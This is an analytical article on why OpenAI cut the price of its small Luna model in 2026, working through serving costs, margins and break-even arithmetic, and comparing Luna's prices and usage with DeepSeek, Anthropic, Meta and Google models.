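Context management reduces the number of tokens an agent needs. In Codex and ChatGPT Work, the agent now loads descriptions of many tools only when it needs them, and cuts off a tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit. It adds new material only at the end of the history, so the earlier part still matches the cached copy. These changes make a task cheaper, but they don't make each token much cheaper to serve, and OpenAI cut the price per token. API customers who run their own agents don't get these savings automatically.

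### Savings of 30% and a cut of 80%

If the two published gains compound fully, a token costs

0.80 × (1 ÷ 1.15) = 0.70

of what it did before, a saving of about 30% (own calculation). To keep the same percentage margin after an 80% price cut, OpenAI would have had to lower the remaining cost by a further 71%.

Even 30% is probably too high for Luna. Speculative decoding speeds up only output generation, so if output accounts for 60% of the serving cost, the combined saving is about 26%. The published gain also came from Sol's draft model, and OpenAI didn't say whether Luna gained as much or when the savings began. Any savings already in place in June could have been factored into the launch price.

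OpenAI's new chip doesn't help explain the cut. Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom's help to run trained models, had only just entered testing in late June, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Four weeks after the price cut, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) said the chip was still going through production checks and that deployment was due to begin by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

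OpenAI might have priced Luna partly on the savings it expected later from the Jalapeño chip. On three open-weight models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the systems OpenAI compared it with. But that would reduce the electricity needed for the same work by 33% to 47% (own calculation), and electricity is only part of the serving cost.

### What could fill the gap

The simplest explanation is that Luna had a very high margin at launch. Its three main list prices were each exactly a fifth of Sol's, which suggests that OpenAI chose a simple ratio rather than calculating the prices from costs. The older GPT-5.4 nano sold for about a fifth of Luna's launch price. If OpenAI covered its costs on nano and Luna costs about as much to run, Luna's margin at launch was at least 80%. But their running costs may differ, because Luna is newer and much more capable, and OpenAI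 hasn't published the size of either model.

OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at half of Luna's new input price and less than half of its new output price, which is another hint about whether the cut can pay for itself. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI attributed the lower prices to improvements in running the models and in caching, so the newer model may be cheaper to serve.

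OpenAI may also have made savings on Luna that it didn't publish. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that OpenAI uses premium systems where capability matters most and favors efficiency where scale and cost matter more. A small model for bulk work is an obvious candidate for cheaper hardware, though Friar didn't say where Luna runs.

Higher usage can lower the cost per token. When a chip loads the model's parameters for one pass, it can use them to generate the next token for many requests at once. A new model with little traffic may serve only a few requests per pass, and ten times the traffic would raise that number. The savings shrink once the machines are busy, so they would be small if Luna already had plenty of traffic in July.

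OpenAI may have accepted a thinner margin, or even a loss, to win customers. It told Reuters that efficiency gains had "partly enabled" the lower prices, so a commercial decision could explain the rest.

The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations, and all of them could be partly true. A high launch margin seems the most likely main cause, because it fits both nano's price and a cut after only three weeks.

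### What OpenAI's margins suggest

OpenAI's overall margins give a rough idea of how profitable Luna might have been. The press has reported two kinds of margin, which differ a lot. One, the compute margin, is the share of revenue left after paying to run models for paying users. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that it reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't released the figures.

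Gross margin also accounts for other costs of providing the service. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In 2025 the company had $13.07 billion in revenue and $7.5 billion in cost of revenue. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024, and cites this as evidence that OpenAI makes money serving its models before paying for research.

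Other estimates are lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that gross margin rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026. Sacra also gives 33%, with $8.4 billion spent on running models in 2025. That $8.4 billion is more than the total cost of revenue in the audited accounts, so either the estimate is too high or the accounts record some of this spending under another heading.

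Suppose Luna had one of these margins at launch, and its serving cost then fell by 30%.

| Margin at launch | Where the figure comes from | Cost of serving $1 of Luna sales after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Compute margin, October 2025 | $1.05 |
| 43% | Gross margin, 2025 | $2.00 |
| 39% | Gross margin, first quarter of 2026 | $2.14 |

*Own calculation, assuming an unchanged mix of tokens.*

If Luna had earned a typical OpenAI margin before the price cut, it would now be selling at a loss. Even at the highest of these margins, OpenAI would spend slightly more than a dollar for each dollar of Luna revenue. The compute margin is the fairest comparison for API sales because it leaves out free users, but it also covers subscriptions and was nine months old when OpenAI cut the price. A single model's margin could easily be well above or below it.

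### The break-even calculation

Selling above cost isn't enough for the cut to pay for itself. OpenAI's total gross profit on Luna also has to rise. Take an amount of usage that cost customers $1 in July, and call OpenAI's cost of serving it *c* dollars. If usage then rises tenfold and the serving cost per token stays the same, gross profit is

July: 1 − c

September: 10 × (0.20 − c) = 2 − 10c

September's gross profit is higher only if *c* is below 1/9, or about 11% of the old price. If the serving cost also fell by 30%, September's gross profit becomes 10 × (0.20 − 0.7*c*) = 2 − 7*c*, and the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%. For the price cut to have raised gross profit, Luna's margin at launch must have been above about 89% without the 30% cost reduction, or above about 83% with it.

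| Serving cost in July | Gross profit in July | September, same cost per token | September, cost per token down 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.95 | $1.50 | $1.65 |
| $0.10 | $0.90 | $1.00 | $1.30 |
| $0.15 | $0.85 | $0.50 | $0.95 |
| $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.00 | $0.60 |
| $0.30 | $0.70 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| $0.60 | $0.40 | −$4.00 | −$2.20 |

*Own calculation for each $1 of Luna sales in July, with ten times the usage in September.*

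The effect on gross profit depends heavily on the serving cost. At 5 cents, the cut raises gross profit by more than half. At 30 cents, it turns a profit into a loss that grows with usage. If Luna's gross margin was 70% at launch, OpenAI would have needed to lower its serving cost by 57% to earn the same gross profit as before.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue makes it harder for the price cut to pay for itself. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that market watchers count an agreement giving Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue among the company's structural problems. If the agreement covers Luna's API sales, OpenAI kept 80 cents of every dollar it charged in July and now keeps 16 of the 20 cents it charges for the same usage. This lowers the two limits to about 9% and 13% of the old price (own calculation).

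The calculation also treats serving cost as money OpenAI would otherwise have kept. That would overstate the cost if the company had rented chips sitting idle, because using them for Luna would add little expense. But in the engineering post, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand was growing faster than capacity, so chips that serve Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens may be unavailable for Sol at $5.

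### Growth that the cut didn't cause

Judging the cut itself means comparing September with what would have happened at the old price, rather than with July as above. OpenAI would have had its engineering savings either way, so the new serving cost applies in both cases. If usage would have grown by a factor of *g* without the cut, the cut raised gross profit only if the new serving cost is below (2 − *g*) ÷ (10 − *g*) of the old price.

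| Usage without the cut | Highest serving cost at which the cut pays, as a share of the old price | Margin needed at the new price |
|---|---|---|
| Half the July level | 15.8% | 21% |
| Same as July | 11.1% | 44% |
| 1.25 times | 8.6% | 57% |
| 1.5 times | 5.9% | 71% |
| 2 times | None | Impossible |

*Own calculation from the tenfold rise.*

If usage would have doubled anyway, revenue is the same with or without the cut, but with the cut OpenAI has to serve five times as many tokens, so the cut reduces profit at any serving cost above zero. The row for 1.25 times corresponds to Sol's growth on OpenRouter, the best available estimate of what would have happened without the cut. In that case, the cut pays for itself only if OpenAI can serve a million input tokens for less than about 9 cents.

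The top row is included because Luna might have lost customers at its old price, which Woolf thought was too high to compete with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If customers would have left over the summer without the cut, a comparison with July makes the cut look worse than it was.

The cut is harder to recoup when customers switch to Luna from OpenAI's other models. When a customer moves a million input tokens from Terra to Luna, OpenAI's revenue drops from $2 to 20 cents, and OpenAI must sell nine million more Luna input tokens to make up the difference. The switch does free some computing capacity. If the customer comes from a rival, OpenAI loses no revenue from its other models.

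#### Free ChatGPT use

The result also gets worse if the tenfold figure includes free chat. If four of every ten Luna tokens in September came from free ChatGPT users, paid usage rose sixfold and revenue rose only 20%. In that case, excluding the cost of free chat, the cut raised gross profit only if serving cost was below 4% of the old price. Including that cost lowers the limit to 2.2%. If half of the tokens were free, paid usage rose fivefold and the cut brought in no extra revenue (own calculation, assuming paid usage would not have grown without the cut).

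Attributing the whole cost of free chat to the price cut would be a bit unfair, because OpenAI was already paying to serve these users with an older model. PitchBook (2026) estimates the cost of free use at about $2.9 billion for 910 million people, or roughly $3.20 each. In the earlier example, 900 million people sending ten short messages a week used 9 trillion tokens a week. If four-fifths of those tokens were input, they would cost about $3.6 million a week at Luna's new list price, or under $200 million a year (own calculation). Real use is probably heavier and includes images and files, but Luna could well have lowered OpenAI's bill for free users. Those users also bring in advertising revenue, which Sacra estimated in August at $1 billion a year.

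### OpenAI's finances before a listing

Analysts were already worried that price cuts would strain OpenAI's finances before it listed its shares, and the company was losing money heavily regardless of Luna. Zitron reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19.18 billion on research and development, and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew by only 18% and the operating margin worsened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* said these figures would probably deepen doubts about whether OpenAI could ever make a profit.

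In the third quarter, which includes two months of Luna's lower price, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, but rose in dollars from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Bloomberg, which Dina cites, listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons revenue had picked up, along with new models and a bigger push into agents. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the previous quarter and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion (own calculation), but those costs cover the whole company, not just Luna.

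Luna is too small a part of these totals for its own profit or loss to be visible in them. A loss of $50 million a month on the model would be only about 1.4% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter. With total losses that large, OpenAI could sell Luna below cost for a long time if it thought this would bring in customers for its more expensive models.

A price war that spread to the larger models would be more serious. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* warned that the damage could reach the wider market if revenue slowed at companies that had tied their balance sheets to huge infrastructure investments. PitchBook puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $15 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2027 and $80 billion for 2028, more than its projected revenue that year. The Decoder reported that OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities after the first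 quarter and didn't need new capital, but a price war with Anthropic and Chinese developers could change that. Anthropic could probably afford such a war for longer, since its adjusted operating profit was 15% of revenue in the third quarter.

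## How Luna compared with rivals and what they did next

Before the cut, Luna cost slightly more than its nearest American rival. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, had the same input price and a lower output price. From 30 July, Luna's input cost a fifth as much as Haiku's, and Willison noted that Luna had also become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. (Willison's post gives Flash-Lite's input price as $.025, which must be a slip for $0.25, because otherwise Flash-Lite's input would have been far cheaper than Luna's.)

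| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, early July | $1.00 | $6.00 | $2,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $500 |
| Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $400 |

*List prices per million tokens. GLM-5.3's is its developer's own price in September. The bills are own calculations for 800 million input tokens and 200 million output tokens, without caching.*

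eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* named a newer Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as Luna's direct competition, along with models from Chinese startups. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, was also promoting its own MAI models as cheaper alternatives to them, according to The Decoder.

### DeepSeek V4 Flash and the cost of a task

The cheapest Chinese models still cost less than Luna. According to 吕, the Chinese brokerage Huatai Securities estimated that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.06 per million tokens, roughly 65% less than Luna, and about 57% less per task.

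The $0.06 is a blended price, which averages what a customer pays for input, cached input and output. Huatai's figures imply a blended price of about $0.17 for Luna. That is lower than Luna's ordinary input price, so the estimate must assume that most tokens are cached. If 70% of the tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output, for example, Luna's average price is

0.7 × $0.02 + 0.2 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $1.20 = $0.174

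which fits Huatai's estimate (own calculation; the mix is an assumption). A customer who caches less would pay more for both models, and the gap between them could be different.

DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 35% as much as Luna per token but 43% as much per task, apparently because it needed more tokens. Assuming both models used the same mix of tokens, V4 Flash used about 1.23 times as many as Luna (0.43 ÷ 0.35). It would have had to use almost three times as many for the two to cost the same per task.

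With other pairs of models, the one with the lower token price costs more to use. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"*, reproduced the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's October figures for the cost of running its full set of tests on each model. The tests cost $7,260 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $5,324 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's token prices were five times as high. They cost $2,503 on GLM-5.3 and $2,407 on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although GLM-5.3 was 30% cheaper for input and 56% cheaper for output. Each model ran at its highest effort setting, where models tend to reason longest. The Sonnet test also used a fallback, which may have added to its cost.

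A model can lose its price advantage if it reasons longer, takes more steps, splits text into more tokens or has a higher price for cached text. Failures also raise the cost of each success. If two models both cost 10 cents per attempt, but one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%, each success costs 12.5 cents with the first and 25 cents with the second, excluding the cost of checking the work.

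By November, three small models, GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember, had the same list price for short prompts, $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Any difference in their cost per task therefore has to come from something other than the basic token prices.

| Model and effort setting | Cost per task | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | $0.04 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | $0.07 | 9.5 |
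| GPT-6 Luna, extra high | $0.10 | 23.5 |
| Muse Ember, extra high | $0.12 | 34 |
| Muse Ember, maximum | $0.14 | 36 |
| Haiku 5.5, extra high | $0.25 | 34.5 |

*Artificial Analysis figures, reproduced by Willison. The scores are approximate readings from a chart.*

Buyers could not have worked out from the price lists how the models compared on cost and score. Haiku at low effort cost less than GPT-6 Luna without reasoning and scored twice as high. At extra-high effort, Haiku cost about twice as much as Ember for nearly the same score.

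According to Hu, Friar said at the Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI was also experimenting with prices based on business outcomes instead of use. This avoids the problem because a customer who pays for a result doesn't need to know how many tokens it took.

### OpenAI's "6 cents on the dollar"

OpenAI said in its announcement that Luna performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, at "roughly 6 cents on the dollar per task" and nearly nine times the speed. It didn't name the older models in that sentence or say which tasks it had used, so outsiders can't reproduce the figure.

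The figure of 6 cents on the dollar is plausible, though. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The monthly workload in the table above would have cost $3,200 on o3, against $400 on Luna after the cut, or 12.5 cents for every dollar spent on o3. To reach 6 cents, Luna would have to do the same work with about half as many tokens (own calculation; o3 is only an example). OpenAI says Sol, Terra and Luna take "a more direct path through work", which could produce a saving of that size.

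Most of the saving came before the price cut. If the 6 cents reflects Luna's new price, the same task would have cost about 30 cents at the launch price, which was five times as high. Luna was already 70% cheaper than the older models on OpenAI's measure when it launched, and the cut saved another 24 cents.

The claim is also of limited use to buyers, since few in July 2026 were choosing between Luna and a leading model from July 2025. They were more likely to be comparing Luna with V4 Flash. If Huatai's 57% also applied to OpenAI's tasks, V4 Flash would have done them for 2 to 3 cents on the dollar.

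OpenAI did compare Luna with one current rival, Anthropic's Fable 5. It said Luna did better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a cost per task nearly 99% lower. Much of that gap comes from list prices. Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, so Luna would be 97.8% cheaper for the same tokens in the four-to-one mix. To bring the saving close to 99%, Luna would also have to use about half as many tokens (own calculation). But Fable 5 was Anthropic's most expensive model, and customers bought it for harder work than sorting messages. A comparison with Haiku 4.5 would have shown a much smaller saving.

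### Friar's comparison with GLM-5.3

In September, Friar compared Luna with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. Hu quotes her as saying that if a customer deploys Luna and compares the two "on a cloud layer, we are cheaper."

This is very probably true of token prices. Two weeks after the talk, Z.ai charged $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output on GLM-5.3, according to a price table that Franzen compiled with links to the developers' own pages. At those prices, the monthly workload costs five times as much on GLM-5.3 as on Luna. Other companies can host GLM-5.3 and charge less, but they would have to charge less than a fifth of Z.ai's price to undercut Luna on that workload. Hosts of the same open model usually charge fairly similar prices, so a gap that large would be surprising.

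"On a cloud layer" could also mean renting machines from a cloud company and running GLM-5.3 on them. The customer then pays by the hour, so the cost per token depends on how busy the machines are. A company with a small or irregular workload would pay for a lot of idle time and would almost certainly save money with Luna. A company that kept its machines busy day and night would pay closer to what GLM-5.3 actually costs to run, which might be well below Z.ai's price.

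The weakness of Friar's comparison is the choice of GLM-5.3. In July, Reuters cited that model's predecessor as nearly matching the leading American models at a lower price, which makes GLM-5.3 more a competitor for Sol than for Luna. On the day Friar spoke, Sol cost $4 for input and $20 for output, so the monthly workload would have cost $7,200 on Sol and $2,000 on GLM-5.3 (own calculation). Luna's natural rival is V4 Flash, which was cheaper than Luna on Huatai's estimates.

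Friar's point holds for a customer who uses GLM-5.3 for simple work that Luna could do equally well. Some companies probably used it this way, since Chinese models of very different sizes share a reputation for being cheap.

### Luna and DeepSeek on OpenRouter in August

On the gateway OpenRouter, V4 Flash still processed far more tokens than Luna after the price cut. 吕 reported that from 3 to 7 August, a partial week, Luna processed 3.54 trillion tokens and V4 Flash processed 11.31 trillion across its old and new versions.

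Figures for the whole week to 9 August come from DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌*.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V4 Flash, new version | DeepSeek | 8.83 |
| 2 | Hy3 | Tencent | 8.05 |
| 3 | V4 Flash, old version | DeepSeek | 5.88 |
| 4 | MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 5.39 |
| 5 | Luna | OpenAI | 4.43 |

OpenRouter handled a record 69 trillion tokens that week, and Luna processed 6.4% of them. The two versions of V4 Flash together processed 3.3 times as many tokens as Luna (own calculation).

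The two Chinese reports drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same numbers. 吕 concluded from the gap that the price cut had failed to stop developers from moving to Chinese open-weight models. DoNews emphasized that Chinese models had held all top five places for weeks until Luna took fifth, and described Luna's entry as a delayed effect of the low price.

DoNews has the better argument, because the gap between two models on one date doesn't show whether the price cut changed Luna's usage. Luna had started from almost nothing on OpenRouter in July. DeepSeek also released the finished version of V4 Flash on the day of OpenAI's cut, so Luna was gaining users during a strong week for its main rival.

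吕 also argued that when models perform similarly, the difference in cost decides everything. Usage on OpenRouter makes that hard to accept. Luna sold there for half its list price in early August, which would have cut DeepSeek's cost advantage per task from 57% to about 14% (own calculation, assuming that V4 Flash's price on OpenRouter matched Huatai's estimate). Yet customers still used more than three times as many V4 Flash tokens as Luna tokens. Many of them had probably built their software around V4 Flash earlier in the year, when Luna either didn't exist or cost far more, and wouldn't have stayed just to save 14%.

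Customers spent only about $385,000 on Luna that week and $880,000 on V4 Flash (own calculation, using Huatai's price for V4 Flash and half of $0.174 for Luna). OpenRouter misses much of DeepSeek's traffic. On 1 August alone, according to 吕, V4 Flash processed 8 trillion tokens on OpenCode, an open-source coding platform. That is almost as many as the new version processed on OpenRouter in a week.

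### Price changes from August to December

OpenAI and its rivals changed prices repeatedly after July. The changes most relevant to Luna are below, each with the strongest link to Luna that a company or reporter made.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Input / output | Connection with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | DeepSeek announced a price rise | No figure | A reporter contrasted it with Luna |
| August | Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent | $2 / $10 | Timing only |
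| 21 August | OpenAI cut Sol's price temporarily | $4 / $20 | Reporters mentioned it alongside Luna's cut |
| 22 September | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Reporters described a general price war |
| 22 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | Luna's successor |
| By 22 September | Meta offered a cheap "Contributor" rate | $0.10 / $0.20 | Timing only |
| By 22 September | Google discounted two Flash models until 31 December | $0.75 / $3.75 | Timing only |
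| 7 October | Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | Anthropic compared its performance with GPT-6 Luna's, and reporters compared the prices |
| About 10 November | Meta released Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | A blogger compared it with GPT-6 Luna |

The changes in August affected larger models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 costs about as much as Terra, so keeping its introductory price did little to win customers from Luna. Anthropic then released Sonnet 5.5 at the same rate on 28 September, according to its *Claude Sonnet 5.5*.

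Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* reported that OpenAI's August price cut for Sol also applied to the credits that subscribers use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. It mentions July's cuts and Anthropic's prices as background but does not attribute the new cut to either.

Anthropic released Opus 5 six days before Luna's cut, at the same price as every Opus model since 4.5, so it was neither a price cut nor a response to Luna. Ars Technica included it in the price war because it cost half as much as Fable 5, and it did give Fable 5 users a cheaper option.

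#### GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI itself made the next big price cut to its cheapest model on 22 September, when it released GPT-6 Luna at half of Luna's input price and 58% below its output price. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that these prices were permanent. The monthly workload that cost $2,000 on Luna in early July cost $180 on GPT-6 Luna, a drop of 91% in under eleven weeks (own calculation).

Willison notes in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (2026) that two older and much weaker OpenAI models, both released in 2025, had cost even less than Luna: GPT-4.1 nano, at $0.10 and $0.40, and GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 and $0.40.

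Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about an hour earlier, at 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output and 60% less for cached input. Neither company probably set its prices in response to the other's announcement that day. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that both attributed the lower prices to efficiency. Opus 5.5's input and output prices matched what Sol had cost since August, so Anthropic may have been responding to Sol's August price cut. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Sol at half those prices.

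Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI. Kharazian saw companies releasing cheaper models that businesses then moved to, and cutting the prices of expensive ones. The Luna cut differed from both because Luna was already OpenAI's cheapest model.

#### Claude Haiku 5.5

Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at $1 for input and $5 for output for almost ten weeks after OpenAI cut Luna's price. It replaced the model with Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, 15 days after the release of GPT-6 Luna. Haiku 5.5 launched at $0.10 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cached input, the same prices as GPT-6 Luna for short prompts.

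Claude Haiku 5.5's price is the clearest case of a rival matching one of OpenAI's prices for a small model, although it matched the price of GPT-6 Luna, not Luna. Anthropic put the two models side by side in the table of test results in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), but didn't say that it had chosen the price to match. Chinese reporters made that connection. 字母榜's *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026) described the new price as a direct challenge to GPT-6 Luna, and 机器之心's *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了* also presented the two models as direct competitors.

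Anthropic had already said in September that a new Haiku was coming, so it didn't build the model in response to GPT-6 Luna. But a company can set a price late, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic arrived at the same three figures by chance.

Haiku's token prices fell by 90%, but Anthropic estimated that customers would save only about 75% on average. One reason is that Haiku 5.5 splits text into smaller tokens. The same text counts as about 30% more tokens than on Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. For a long prompt tested in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026), the increase was about 25%.

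The other reason is that the low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For longer prompts, every price is five times as high. Allowing for the extra tokens, the cost falls by 87% for short prompts and 35% for long ones. An average saving of 75% therefore implies that long prompts accounted for a little under a quarter of spending on Haiku 4.5 (own calculation). 机器之心 reported that they made up only about 10% of requests, but each was expensive.

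GPT-6 Luna's price doesn't rise until 272,000 input tokens, and then only to $0.20 and $0.75. The difference matters for agents because their history grows with every request. The 30-request job in the earlier example reaches a history of 60,000 tokens and costs about 2.4 cents on either model. A 60-request job passes 100,000 tokens after the fiftieth request and costs about 6.5 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 12.9 cents on Haiku 5.5. Haiku's last ten requests cost more than its first fifty (own calculation, assuming perfect caching and the same storage charge and number of tokens for both models).

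Haiku outperformed GPT-6 Luna on Anthropic's tests. It completed 72.4% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 48.9% for GPT-6 Luna, and scored 39.2% on a coding test, compared with 16.4%. But Haiku got that coding score at maximum effort, and at its default medium effort it scored about 20%, not far above GPT-6 Luna. According to 机器之心, Artificial Analysis found that an average task cost about $0.21 at maximum effort, roughly four times the $0.05 it cost at medium.

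The same day, Anthropic also halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10, matching the price 字母榜 gives for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and announced monthly API credits for subscribers to its Max and Team plans. Later in October, as Willison noted, OpenAI introduced almost identical credits for subscribers to its $100, $200 and $500 plans.

#### Meta's prices and the flagship models

By 22 September, Meta listed its Muse Spark model at two low rates, a normal rate of $1.25 and $4.25 and a "Contributor" rate of $0.10 and $0.20. The discount of more than 90% suggests that customers on the Contributor rate give Meta something in return, perhaps their data, so that rate isn't directly comparable to Luna's price.

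Muse Ember, which Meta released around 10 November, is a better comparison. Its basic price is the same as GPT-6 Luna's and Haiku 5.5's, and its cached input costs less than half as much, at $0.004 per million tokens. Meta advertised its cost per task, saying no model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard scored higher for less. Willison placed it in the same category as Luna and Haiku. Since three companies were charging the same $0.10 and $0.50, OpenAI's September price seems to have become the going rate for small American models, though not for Google's.

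Cheaper small models didn't immediately bring down the prices of the largest ones. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and Willison thought the price war had reached only the models below them. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price and cut the cost of cached input from $1 to $0.40. Both new models still cost 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, and Luna's price probably had little to do with these cuts.

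#### Prices that rose or stayed high

Some developers were raising prices during the same months, which doesn't fit a simple price war. On 6 August, the day OpenAI made Luna the default in free ChatGPT, DeepSeek announced plans to raise its API prices, probably by a large amount. 吕 contrasted the two decisions and attributed DeepSeek's to a shortage of capacity. Heavy use by agents made the service less stable at busy times, and selling more at a low price increased DeepSeek's losses.

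DeepSeek's later prices fit that explanation. By 22 September, its newer V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output at quiet times, and double that at peak hours. A company with plenty of spare capacity would have little reason to charge more when demand was highest.

The changes removed much of DeepSeek's price advantage over OpenAI. For the token mix that fits Huatai's estimate, V4.1 Flash would cost at least $0.09 per million tokens off-peak and $0.18 at peak, even if cached input were free. V4 Flash had cost about $0.06 in August. GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.077, less than V4.1 Flash at any hour (own calculation).

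That could be different for agents that reread a lot of cached text, because DeepSeek had made cached input especially cheap. 光锥智能's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀”* (2026) gave DeepSeek the advantage for this reason, but treated GPT-6 Luna's other prices as equal to DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

Z.ai had raised its API prices even earlier, by a total of 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400%, according to Kaiyuan Securities figures that 吕 cites. This is another sign that usage can grow for reasons other than a lower price. The increases also helped Friar's comparison, since they came before OpenAI cut Luna's price.

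Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, priced its Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 on 23 October, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. In Moonshot's own tests, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both cost more. Moonshot was competing on value for money rather than on having the lowest price.

Google offered temporary discounts. It sold Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash at half price until 1 January 2027, when they would return to $1.50 and $7.50. It also launched the larger Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 and $10, with both due to double in price on 1 December. A temporary discount lets a company attract customers without committing to a low price, but customers who know when the price will rise have less reason to build a product around the model.

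Google didn't match GPT-6 Luna's price with its cheapest Gemini 4 model either. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in mid-November, costs $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, 15 times as much as GPT-6 Luna or Haiku 5.5. Google also uses Hydrogen in its free tier and for AI features in its search engine, so the model isn't only for API sales.

OpenAI also had a temporary price, the August promotion on Sol. Returning to the old prices, listed in the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), would raise the input price by 25% and the output price by 50%. But by late November, when the promotion could end, customers could buy GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, so an increase would mainly affect those who hadn't yet moved to a newer model.
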